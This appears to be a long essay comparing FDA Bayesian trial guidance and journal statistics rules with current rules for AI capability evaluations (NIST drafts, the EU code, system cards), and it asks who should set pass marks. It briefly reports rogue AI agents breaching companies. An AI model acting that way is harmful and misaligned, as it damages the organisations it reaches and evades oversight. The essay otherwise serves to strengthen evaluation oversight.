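The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first accepted Bayesian analyses for medical devices. According to *Bayesian guidance released*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, the agency's device centre had accepted applications with these analyses since the late 1990s. It issued draft guidance in May 2006, took on more staff who knew the techniques, and published the final *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) in February 2010. Companies liked the approach because earlier studies could count towards the result, so a new trial could be smaller or shorter. In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, Viele (2026), a statistician at a consultancy that designs Bayesian trials, adds that devices tend to change in small steps, so data on the last version are more likely to apply to the next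 one.

Drugs took much longer. *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (Talpos, 2026) reports that proponents of Bayesian methods blame feuding between the schools of statistics at first, and later a shortage of people trained in the methods. FDA accepted some Bayesian analyses in the meantime. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product.

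FDA published general guidance for drugs, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, in January 2026. The agency's statisticians wrote it and drew their examples from past submissions. The regulated companies influenced the timing. They pay fees that help fund FDA's reviews, and when Congress last renewed the fees, FDA and the industry agreed that the agency would publish a draft on this subject.

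The document is not binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA asked for comments by 13 March 2026. A later RAPS report on a different FDA document, *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*, still calls this one a draft. China's regulator released its own guidance shortly after FDA's, according to the RWE Collaborative (2026), a group at Duke University.

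Europe is further behind. The EMA says there is a "lack of clarity" about when a Bayesian analysis can support a drug's approval, and it plans to publish its position in June 2028. A 2025 ICH draft guideline, E20, covers trials that change course in response to interim results. Under the draft, sponsors of these trials should plan the changes in advance and limit the chance of a wrong conclusion, whether or not they use Bayesian methods.

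### FDA's conditions

Under the FDA draft, a Bayesian trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum is high enough. The company has to fix both numbers in advance, and FDA describes three ways to justify them:

1. Choose the required probability so that a drug with no effect would succeed at most 2.5% of the time, as in a conventional trial.
2. Use a prior that accurately summarises the existing evidence, and take the posterior at face value. If it gives a 98% probability that the drug works, FDA and the company must decide whether a 2% risk of an ineffective drug is acceptable.
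3. Weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

Viele reports that most Bayesian trials at FDA so far have used the first. Harrell, a statistician who welcomes the draft, says in his post *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) that FDA has never before put forward purely Bayesian measures of how a trial performs.

The usual 2.5% standard is stricter than the 5% in the running example, so 30 failures in a row would not be enough for a drug regulator, who would want 36.

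#### Priors

A company that wants to include outside evidence in its prior has to explain why, including whether it could manage without that evidence. FDA wants the company to set the criteria for including studies before it searches for them, look for unfavourable evidence as well as favourable, and explain why it left any source out. The agency prefers data on individual patients to published summaries. It also suggests that companies decide how much to borrow from other trials before they see those trials' results. In FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, agency statistician James Travis adds that evidence meant to support an approval should ideally be as good as a late-stage trial.

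FDA also asks how much the prior contributes. One measure is its *effective sample size*, the number of patients who would supply the same amount of information. For a beta prior, this is the sum of its two numbers. The prior the developer built from its own 100 failures, Beta(1, 101), therefore counts as 102 attempts, more than three times the size of the official test.

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company uses trials in adults to support a drug for children. FDA warns that adult results counted at full weight would often meet the success criterion by themselves and overwhelm the results of the children's trial. Its remedy is to discount the borrowed data. A *static* discount fixes the weight in advance, as with Beta(1, 11), where each of the developer's failures counted as a tenth of an attempt. A *dynamic* discount depends on how well the old and new data agree.

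A *mixture prior* is a simple dynamic method. Suppose the regulator gives the developer's prior and the uniform prior a weight of 50% each. After the test, Bayes' theorem shifts the weight towards whichever of the two predicted the results better:

| Successes in 30 attempts | Weight left on the developer's prior | Probability of a rate above 10% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 0.2% | Pass |
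| 1 | 85% | 2.6% | Pass |
| 2 | 55% | 17% | Fail |
| 7 | 0.05% | 99% | Fail |

With the developer's prior alone, the model would have passed even with seven successes. The mixture prevents this, but a model with one success would still pass. A model exactly at the limit would pass 18% of the time under the mixture, compared with 4% under the uniform prior and 99% under the developer's.

FDA advises against judging a prior by how much it raises the false positive rate. A company that borrows evidence of a benefit is already assuming that the drug has some effect, so FDA considers it inconsistent to judge the borrowing by what would happen if the drug had none. Viele says that in practice the company and FDA negotiate how large an increase to allow. FDA's argument is weaker for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. A regulator orders an official test because the developer's own record might be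 misleading, so it needs to know how often the decision rule would pass a model whose capabilities are right at the allowed limit.

#### Simulation and early agreement

Companies have to show how their design would perform, usually by simulating many trials under a plausible range of assumptions, and FDA asks for the simulation code. If a design isn't tied to the 2.5% error rate, the company averages its performance over a *design prior*, which describes the drugs the trial might test. The design prior can differ from the *analysis prior* used on the real data, and FDA wants companies to try pessimistic design priors too.

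These simulations can also estimate what share of approved products are bad, which the conventional error rate doesn't measure. Suppose nine out of ten models submitted for the 30-attempt test are exactly at the limit, and the rest have a true success rate of 1%. The test passes only 4.2% of the models at the limit, but they make up 34% of all the models that pass, because so many of the submitted models are at the limit.

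The FDA wants all of this before the trial starts, early enough for its reviewers to respond, and recommends a meeting for complex designs. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a purely Bayesian design requires the company and the agency to agree on how to measure the design's performance. Viele finds the draft vague about how they should reach that agreement. Experts have different beliefs, so two companies with similar drugs could face different demands, and a new reviewer might reject a prior that the previous one had accepted.

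### What the commenters wanted

Most of the published comments were supportive, and many came from companies that would benefit from looser conditions. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that two American trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, feared that the paperwork would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. Both wanted FDA to make clear that the methods are not just for rare diseases and children. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked for more care in borrowing data, since data on adults may apply to teenagers but not to infants.

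PhRMA also argued that priors designed to contain no information need less justification, but Viele describes a case where this fails. Under a beta prior whose two parameters are both tiny, five successes out of five can give a 99.95% probability that the true success rate is above 99.9%. Viele says that experienced statisticians know to avoid this problem, and that it seldom matters in trials large enough to produce both successes and failures. Tests for dangerous capabilities, however, often produce only failures.

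Statisticians disagreed more sharply. In *This Week at FDA*, Al-Faruque (2026) summarises three responses published in the medical journal JAMA. Andrew Gelman and his co-authors thought Bayesian methods well suited to FDA's mission, and J. Jack Lee and his co-authors were equally enthusiastic. Scott Evans and his co-authors objected to presenting the change as modernisation and said the change could compromise the safeguards that make trial results reliable. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes his side's reply to the charge of subjectivity, which is that FDA already relies on informal clinical judgement and a transparent Bayesian analysis can improve on that.

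Both sides have a point. If reviewers already take earlier trials into account informally, a written prior makes their reasoning easier to check. If the prior replaces a second trial, the standard of proof may fall. In the slides *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*, the European assessor van de Ven asks how regulators can keep their tests equally severe whichever approach a company takes. The FDA draft doesn't fully answer that question.

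### A Bayesian trial that nobody disputed

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial shows how the first of FDA's three routes works. FDA set the standard before any company had results. In June 2020 it told developers of Covid-19 vaccines that it expected an observed efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the interval around that estimate above 30%. Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the rate of disease.

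Half of the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo. If the vaccine's efficacy is $VE$, the probability $\theta$ that any given case of Covid-19 occurs in the vaccine group is

$$\theta = \frac{1 - VE}{2 - VE}.$$

This is 50% for a useless vaccine, about 41% for an efficacy of 30%, and about 5% for an efficacy of 95%.

The trial's protocol set the prior for $\theta$ at Beta(0.700102, 1), which has an average of 41%. It is worth only 1.7 cases, and it gives a 54% probability to an efficacy above 30%. The protocol also fixed five occasions on which the companies could declare success, and the posterior probability of an efficacy above 30% that each would require:

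| Cases in both groups | Probability required | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.5% | 6 |
| 62 | 99.5% | 15 |
| 92 | 99.5% | 25 |
| 120 | 99.5% | 35 |
| 164 | 98.6% | 53 |

The companies chose these thresholds so that a vaccine with 30% efficacy would succeed at one of the five analyses no more than 2.5% of the time. Anyone who distrusted the prior could therefore judge the plan by its error rate.

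The trial did not follow the plan exactly. After talking to FDA, the companies dropped the interim analysis at 32 cases, and by the time those discussions ended there were 94. They announced the change with the interim result in November 2020. The change did little harm, because dropping an early analysis removes a chance to succeed by luck, and the rule could supply a pass mark for 94 cases as easily as for 92.

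Polack, Thomas and colleagues (2020) reported the final result in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*. Of 170 cases, 8 were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy was 95.0% (95% credible interval 90.3% to 97.6%), and the probability that true efficacy exceeded 30% was over 99.99%. The FDA authorised emergency use in December, less than five months after the main part of the trial began.

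The choice of Bayesian statistics made almost no difference to this outcome. An exact conventional interval runs from 90.0% to 97.9%. The trial is good evidence that a regulator can accept a Bayesian plan without lowering its standards, but it wasn't a hard test of Bayesian methods, because 170 cases would have outweighed almost any reasonable prior, and this one was worth only 1.7 cases.

### A journal that banned p-values

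Journals can change their rules much faster than regulators. In 2014 David Trafimow, editor of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, told authors that they no longer had to include significance tests. A year later, he and Michael Marks banned the tests. Authors had to remove p-values and any statement that a difference was or was not significant. The editors also banned confidence intervals, arguing that a 95% interval does not have a 95% probability of containing the true value. They said they would judge Bayesian analyses case by case. They asked instead for thorough descriptive statistics and encouraged larger samples.

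The editors based the decision on the argument that, because a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, it gives no good reason to reject one. The premise is right, and the American Statistical Association endorsed it a year later. But it doesn't follow that papers are better without any measure of uncertainty, and the editors had not tested this.

In *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology After Their p-Value Ban*, Fricker, Burke and colleagues (2019) examined the 31 articles that the journal published in 2016, the first full year after the ban. In several, the authors claimed more than the data would have supported if they had considered statistical significance. Most readers could not have noticed, because the articles lacked the information needed to check.

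The study shows that the ban failed to prevent overclaiming. It can't show that overclaiming increased, because it covers one small journal and only articles from after the ban. In the running example, an author under this rule could report 0 successes in 30 attempts but not the upper limit of 9.5%. A careful reader could calculate that limit from the two counts, but usually couldn't do the same for a study with several groups and repeated measurements, and would have to trust the author's claim that a difference was more than noise.

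### Journals that admit several approaches

The Psychonomic Society, an association of experimental psychologists, took a milder course. In 2012 its publications and ethics committees and the editors of its journals drew up joint guidelines on statistics. According to the guidelines, significance tests mislead when samples are small, when researchers run many tests, or when they keep adding participants until a result becomes significant. Authors may still use the tests, but they have to show how uncertain their results are. They can use either confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals to do this.

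This avoids the main fault of the ban, since no article should leave readers without a measure of uncertainty. But an editor who accepts several approaches must be able to tell whether an author has done each one properly, and many published Bayesian analyses omit the information the editor would need. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) collects surveys of the problem. Of 17 articles on medical devices, only 24% fully reported the prior and 18% reported a sensitivity analysis. In a broader survey of 99 applied articles, 55.6% left out the numbers that define the prior, and 87.9% did not test whether a different prior would change the result. FDA's device guidance doesn't seem to have led to good reporting outside the agency, although these surveys cover published articles and companies may well tell FDA more.

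Kruschke's own checklist has six steps:

1. Explain the model and the prior.
2. Report how the computer found the posterior and whether the calculation was reliable.
3. Describe the posterior and check that the model can reproduce the data.
4. State any decision and the rule behind it.
5. Show whether other priors would change the result or the decision.
6. Publish the code and, where possible, the data.

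The first step includes a *prior predictive check*, in which the analyst simulates data from the prior alone to see whether they look plausible. The uniform prior in the running example would do badly on this check, because about half of the simulated datasets would have more than 15 successes in 30 attempts. The fifth step would show that the verdict in that example depends on the prior.

Kruschke acknowledges that the checklist covers what to report, not which analysis is best, and that it assumes authors are honest about everything they ran. An author could complete every item while reporting only the one analysis out of twenty that worked. Kruschke also observes that many researchers wrongly believe they already follow such guidelines, so a journal that only recommends a checklist should expect some articles to omit items. Editors could refuse to send an article for review until it includes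 every item, which takes little statistical skill.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Several of FDA's conditions would work for AI with hardly any change, and none of them requires an evaluation body to favour one school of statistics. The body could publish its limit before developers apply, as FDA did with the 30% floor for vaccines. It could also require that a prior include unfavourable results, ask for the prior's effective sample size, and review the simulation code before the test.

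AI developers would often find it harder than drug companies to justify borrowing earlier data. Drug companies borrow because patients with rare diseases are scarce and it may be wrong to enrol more children than necessary. If another attempt at a dangerous task costs a few dollars of computing time, the developer can run more attempts and has little reason to count old ones. Borrowing is easier to defend when each attempt needs a team of experts for a week, or when the test is a trial with human participants.

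Drug trials are also much harder to try out privately before filing a plan. Pfizer and BioNTech could not have vaccinated 20,000 people in secret, seen the result and then written a protocol to match, but an AI developer could make 30 attempts at a test and do just that. A plan filed with a regulator is therefore stronger evidence in medicine than in AI, unless someone outside the AI company runs the official test or can inspect the company's logs.

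The FDA's guidance is formally optional, but companies follow it because they need the agency's approval to sell a drug. Journal editors have similar but weaker power over anyone who wants to publish in their journal. An evaluation body can write equally good conditions, but if it can't delay a release, a developer that dislikes them can decline to take part.

The largest difference is how much the product can change after testing. Each dose of an approved vaccine is supposed to match what the volunteers received, and the manufacturer needs permission for important changes to how it is made. A developer may alter a model's safeguards, tools or instructions the week after a test, and the 30 failures then describe a system that nobody uses any more. Medical devices are a closer comparison than drugs because they also go through many versions, but evidence about an old device is useful only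 because the new one is usually similar. A model might be similar enough after a small update, but a new generation trained to be more capable probably would not be.

Conditions can change even if the product stays the same. The 95% efficacy figure measured protection against the variants of 2020, and the same vaccine did much less to prevent infection once the Omicron variant spread. People also find new ways to attack AI models after the test is over. A pass should therefore specify the exact system tested, include an expiry date, and list the changes that would require a new test sooner.

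## Who sets the rules for AI evaluations now

No rules for AI evaluation are yet as detailed as the FDA's conditions for priors. Most existing rules are advice, and several are still drafts. The European Union's rules have the most legal force, but their criteria are general and don't specify a statistical method.

### American guidance on benchmarks

The US government's main source of advice on AI evaluation is a small centre at NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (National Institutes of Health, 2026) applies the existing legal definition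 of AI to the new term, so "SI" covers ordinary AI systems too.

On 30 January 2026 the centre published a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, adoption is voluntary, and the guide is mainly for technical staff at developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside evaluators. Comments closed on 31 March. The International Network's July guide still cites the first draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

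NIST's draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*, 2026). As quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together: the random sampling of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of the test questions. Miller splits the variance of a score in the same way. NIST also warns that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, although changing either can shift the results.

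An evaluator could follow the advice on intervals and standard errors and still report something useless. In the running example, "0%, standard error 0" and an exact upper limit of 9.5% both nominally quantify the uncertainty, but a regulator can learn how high the success rate could be only from the upper limit.

NIST's advice on measurement normally allows this latitude. The draft draws on Technical Note 1900, a general guide to measurement uncertainty. In it, NIST advises anyone inferring a quantity from scattered observations, such as a success rate from repeated attempts, to "use an appropriate statistical method", ideally with a statistician's help in choosing and applying it. An older NIST guide, *Type A Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty*, permits "any valid statistical method". Neither phrase helps a regulator and a developer who disagree about which methods are appropriate or valid.

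### NIST's answer to who chooses

NIST AI 800-3, the February 2026 report on multilevel models discussed earlier, makes the evaluator responsible for determining the best method for the goals and the data. "There is no one-size-fits-all formula for quantifying AI performance," NIST writes. NIST also wants evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions.

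The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but far too wide for benchmark accuracy, so no single formula could serve both purposes. But this doesn't mean the evaluator should choose the formula. A regulator could prescribe one for each purpose, or let the evaluator propose a method and keep the right to refuse it. NIST's position suits a company that is testing a model for its own use and will suffer the consequences of a mistake, but it is less suitable when the evaluator is the developer and other people will suffer them.

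Another draft from August gives organisations even more freedom. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) A hospital and a bank need different tests, so customisation makes sense for buyers. But if each developer submitted a different assessment, a regulator would struggle to hold all the developers to the same limit.

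### What the commenters asked for

CAISI based the benchmark draft on its work with leading American AI organisations and on NIST's measurement research. It then invited anyone to comment, and asked in particular which practices were established and which were only emerging. It said it didn't plan to publish the responses, although the law might require it to disclose them. Unless they are disclosed, outsiders will have to rely on comments that critics publish themselves to judge whether CAISI addressed the criticism in the final version.

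The Princeton researchers did publish theirs. They had run 14 frontier models more than 500 times in total and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of an evaluation, whereas the draft treats the number of runs as a choice, with more runs reducing uncertainty but costing more.

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks on average. The first always succeeds at the same 70% and always fails at the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of success at any task on each run. After a single run, their scores look alike. Over five runs, the number the Princeton team used, the first agent completes 70% of the tasks in every run, and the second completes $0.7^5$, or about 17%, in every run. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail. The Princeton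 team also wants evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, since an average gives the same weight to a badly formatted answer and a deleted database.

Repeated runs are useful, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a group that works on safety standards for AI agents, points out that NIST names outside evaluators among the draft's readers but wrote its nine practices for internal and voluntary use. Certification needs more, including defined pass marks, evaluators independent of the developer, and a record of who has handled the evidence. The Box Commons also asks NIST to advise on how often to repeat an evaluation and what should trigger a new one. It reports that some insurers already use evaluation results to price cover for companies that operate AI systems.

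Other commenters cared more about what evaluations should measure. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and 17 other civil society groups asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for benchmarks in areas such as housing and lending (EPIC, 2026). Neither Princeton nor The Box Commons asked NIST to choose between schools of statistics. Commenters saw more urgent gaps in what evaluators test, how often they test it and what the results are for.

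### Uplift studies

When the centre released the benchmark draft, it said it expected to produce more voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on *uplift*, the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have access to AI. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

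Uplift studies raise harder statistical questions than most benchmarks because human participants are expensive and evaluators cannot easily rerun the studies. In the biology trial described earlier, the registered test showed no benefit from AI models, while a Bayesian model the team chose later indicated a probable benefit. A developer could use accurate numbers to emphasize the first result, and a campaigner could do the same with the second.

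To prevent this, guidance on uplift would have to specify which result takes priority when a registered analysis and a later one conflict. It would also have to specify what follows from a trial that, like this one, is too small to rule out a benefit.

### The White House framework

The US government also tests some models itself. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework covers hacking capabilities, and the White House announced it weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

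The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but it could publish the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the limit on the success rate and the form of analysis without revealing any task. In the running example, a reader could check the whole argument from "30 attempts, no successes, limit of 10%" without knowing what the dangerous task was. Because the metrics are undisclosed, nobody outside the arrangement can tell how strict a standard a passing model has met.

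The centre's position makes outside scrutiny more important. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the centre could alter or tone down its findings as a result, to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring it more influence and money.

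Neither outcome is certain, but the loss of the published reports already harms statistical practice. General advice such as "use an appropriate method" is much clearer when the adviser publishes its own analyses, which evaluators can copy and critics can check for mistakes. CAISI still issues advice on how to evaluate models, as the uplift draft shows, but evaluators have fewer examples of how the centre follows it.

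In September, President Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

### The International Network

The International Network's July 2026 guide is also advisory. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. The guide grew out of the members' own work and supplements the NIST draft. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

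The guide's statistical advice is mostly about planning. The International Network recommends a *power analysis*, which calculates a test's power before anyone runs it. In the running example, this would have shown the evaluators that a 30-attempt test often fails even a very safe model, and that the 46-attempt version does so much less often. The Network acknowledges that evaluators have limited budgets, and considers it still an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

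The guide also tells evaluators to validate automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias. The essay example in an earlier section shows why the check for bias is needed even when the grader agrees well with people.

One rule on fairness between models is that evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may give each model a different prompt if the aim is to find out the best each can do. Tailoring prompts is sensible when testing for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker would do the same. But a comparison between two models then partly measures how hard the evaluators worked on each.

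The members left the interpretation of results out of the guide. They also excluded tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, although they say that many of the practices also apply to agents. For uplift studies, the guide refers readers to suggestions from RAND, an American research organisation. In the running example, an evaluator could use the guide to decide how many attempts to make, but would find no advice on whether 30 failures show that the model is safe enough. Governments may find it easier to agree on how to run a test than on how much risk to accept, but setting a pass mark requires a decision about risk.

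### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act does not specify what those protocols should contain, but a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code for the European Commission, with contributions from around a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups.

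Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

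Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. *Internal validity* means the result reflects the model's behaviour in the test rather than a fault in how the evaluators ran or analysed it. *External validity* means the result also holds in real-world conditions. *Reproducibility* means someone who repeats the evaluation gets a consistent result.

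Applying any of these three criteria requires a statistical method, but none of them specifies one. For reproducibility, suppose the model in the running example has a true success rate of 1%, and the AI Office has an independent team repeat the 30 attempts exactly. The team has a 26% chance of seeing at least one success. If "reproducible" means that the second test must give the same verdict, an honest evaluation of a fairly safe model would fail about a quarter of the time. If it means only that the two results must be statistically compatible, 0 successes and 1 success qualify, but so do 0 and 3, since an exact test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.24. With so few attempts, the lenient reading would hardly ever expose a bad evaluation.

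Internal validity is just as open to interpretation. A regulator could take it to require an exact interval, good coverage in simulations or a plan fixed in advance. A developer could argue that a well-run test with a textbook standard error is enough. Broad criteria let the rules keep up with the science, but the AI Office's staff will have to decide case by case exactly what the criteria require. The main difference from the American approach is that a public authority in the EU can reject the evaluator's choice of method, whereas NIST's guidance leaves the final decision to the evaluator.

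### Conferences and journals

Academic venues require authors to address statistics, though authors can often comply without doing any statistics. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. The 2025 checklist includes a question about whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors may answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should explain what source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed.

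Authors must address the question, but they may answer "no" and give a reason. The instructions list as an acceptable reason that the error bars would be too expensive to compute. This is reasonable for a conference, since some experiments are too expensive to repeat and readers can discount a paper that reports a single run. The same exemption would be dangerous in a safety rule, because the most capable models tend to be the most expensive to test.

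The checklist allows error bars that extend one standard error either side of the estimate, provided that authors say so. Arawjo's criticism of AI companies' charts showed that readers tend to mistake such bars for something stronger. More usefully, the checklist warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. For example, the textbook interval after one success in 30 attempts runs from about −3% to 10%.

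ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, has a similar checklist. It includes questions on whether authors report summary statistics such as error bars, and whether readers can tell if a figure is an average, a maximum or the result of a single run. The second question addresses the common practice of reporting only the best run without saying so, which can make results look much better than the average.

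These checklists seem to have had a limited effect. One of the eight recommendations that Bean and colleagues make to the field is still *Use statistical methods to compare models*, and few of the benchmark papers they reviewed did so. Their review goes up to 2024, by which time NeurIPS had used a checklist for several years. But it doesn't compare papers from before and after the checklist, so the use of these methods could have increased from an even lower level.

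The *Nature* family of journals goes further, having authors in the life and behavioural sciences complete a reporting summary that covers several schools of statistics. For significance tests, authors should report the test statistic, the effect size and, where possible, an exact p-value. For Bayesian analyses, they should report their choice of prior and simulation settings. For data with several levels, they have to identify the level at which they ran their tests. The form doesn't rank these approaches, but an editor can use it to send back an incomplete analysis of any kind. An AI conference could adopt most of it without deciding which school is right.

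### What developers report

Developers describe their safety tests in *system cards*, which they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for o3-mini, from January 2025, is unusually open about its statistics. It gives 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap that redraws the model's attempts but treats the set of questions as fixed. The intervals therefore describe benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. OpenAI warned that they can understate the uncertainty when the set of questions is very small, or when the pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

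Those are the conditions of the running example, where a bootstrap interval has zero width. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the weakness, but the weakness still affects the result. The exact interval would have avoided it without extra work, and no outside rule required OpenAI to use it.

The Claude Opus 4 system card, from May 2025, shows how much discretion a developer has in interpreting a result. Anthropic tested whether the model helped people write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but the company decided it was too close to rule out a serious danger and released the model with stricter safeguards.

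Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on each of the two averages. If those margins are standard errors, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 7.6. The trial was therefore compatible with no benefit and with a benefit far above the level Anthropic considered significant. The company was right to be cautious about such a weak measurement. But Anthropic had chosen the size of the trial and both thresholds, and it also decided what to do when the result fell near one of them. A less careful company could have declared the model safe because the same 2.53 was below 2.8.

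Both cards are well over a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones they describe, but they show that statistical expertise inside a company doesn't produce a consistent standard by itself. Miller published his formulas while working at Anthropic, but they are recommendations to the field, so a developer can follow them in one evaluation and not in the next.

### Which rules name a method

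The table sorts the rules by how much they specify. "Names a method" means the document mentions a particular technique, even if only as an option.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Statistics | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's benchmark draft | No | Asks for uncertainty, as confidence intervals or standard errors | Evaluator |
| NIST's report on statistical models | No | Names a method: multilevel models, as one promising option | Evaluator |
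| White House framework | No | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| International Network's guide | No | Names a method for planning (power analysis), but excludes interpretation | Evaluator |
| EU code, Appendix 3 | Signatories, backed by the AI Act | Three general criteria that name no method | Developer, subject to the AI Office |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors must answer it | Asks for uncertainty, or a reason for leaving it out | Author |
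| *Nature* reporting summary | Authors in some fields must complete it | Names what to report for tests, Bayesian analyses and multilevel data | Author, subject to the editor |
| System cards | No common statistical standard | Varies by company and by test | Developer |

Only the AI Office and the journal editors in this table can refuse an analysis they consider unsound, and an editor's refusal does not delay a model's release. None of the published rules states how many failures in a row would be enough for a model to pass, or whether a developer may count its own earlier tests.

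## Who should decide: developers, evaluators, journals, regulators or statisticians

Choosing how many failures in a row a model needs in order to pass involves a technical question and a judgment about risk. The technical question is whether the method does what its users claim, such as passing a model at the 10% limit no more than 5% of the time. A statistician can settle that with a proof or a simulation, but has no special authority over how much risk of each kind of mistake to accept, which depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

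Philosophers discuss the second decision as a problem of *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on the harm a mistake would do. People rightly want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists cannot avoid value judgements in their work.

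Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Yudkowsky's proposal to publish only likelihoods is appealing for the same reason, and it suits a journal. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an observation. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours is less likely to miss a poison but more likely to raise a false alarm. Evaluators face a similar choice when a model completes most of a dangerous task.

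### Separating facts from values in a pass mark and a prior

The two decisions come apart fairly cleanly for a pass mark. With 30 attempts, a regulator might consider these two:

| Pass mark | Share of models at the 10% limit that pass | Share of models with a 1% rate that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | 4.2% | 26% |
| At most one success | 18.4% | 3.6% |

Anyone who accepts the assumptions will get the same figures. Compared with the strict mark, the lenient mark passes 14 more of every 100 models at the limit and fails 22 fewer of every 100 models at 1%. If the regulator expects equal numbers of each, the strict mark does less harm if wrongly passing a model is at least 1.6 times as bad as wrongly failing one. If it expects nine models at 1% for every one at the limit, wrongly passing a model has to be at least 14 times as bad. A statistician can supply the error rates and help estimate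 the mix of models, but a public body should decide how much worse it is to wrongly pass a model than to wrongly fail one.

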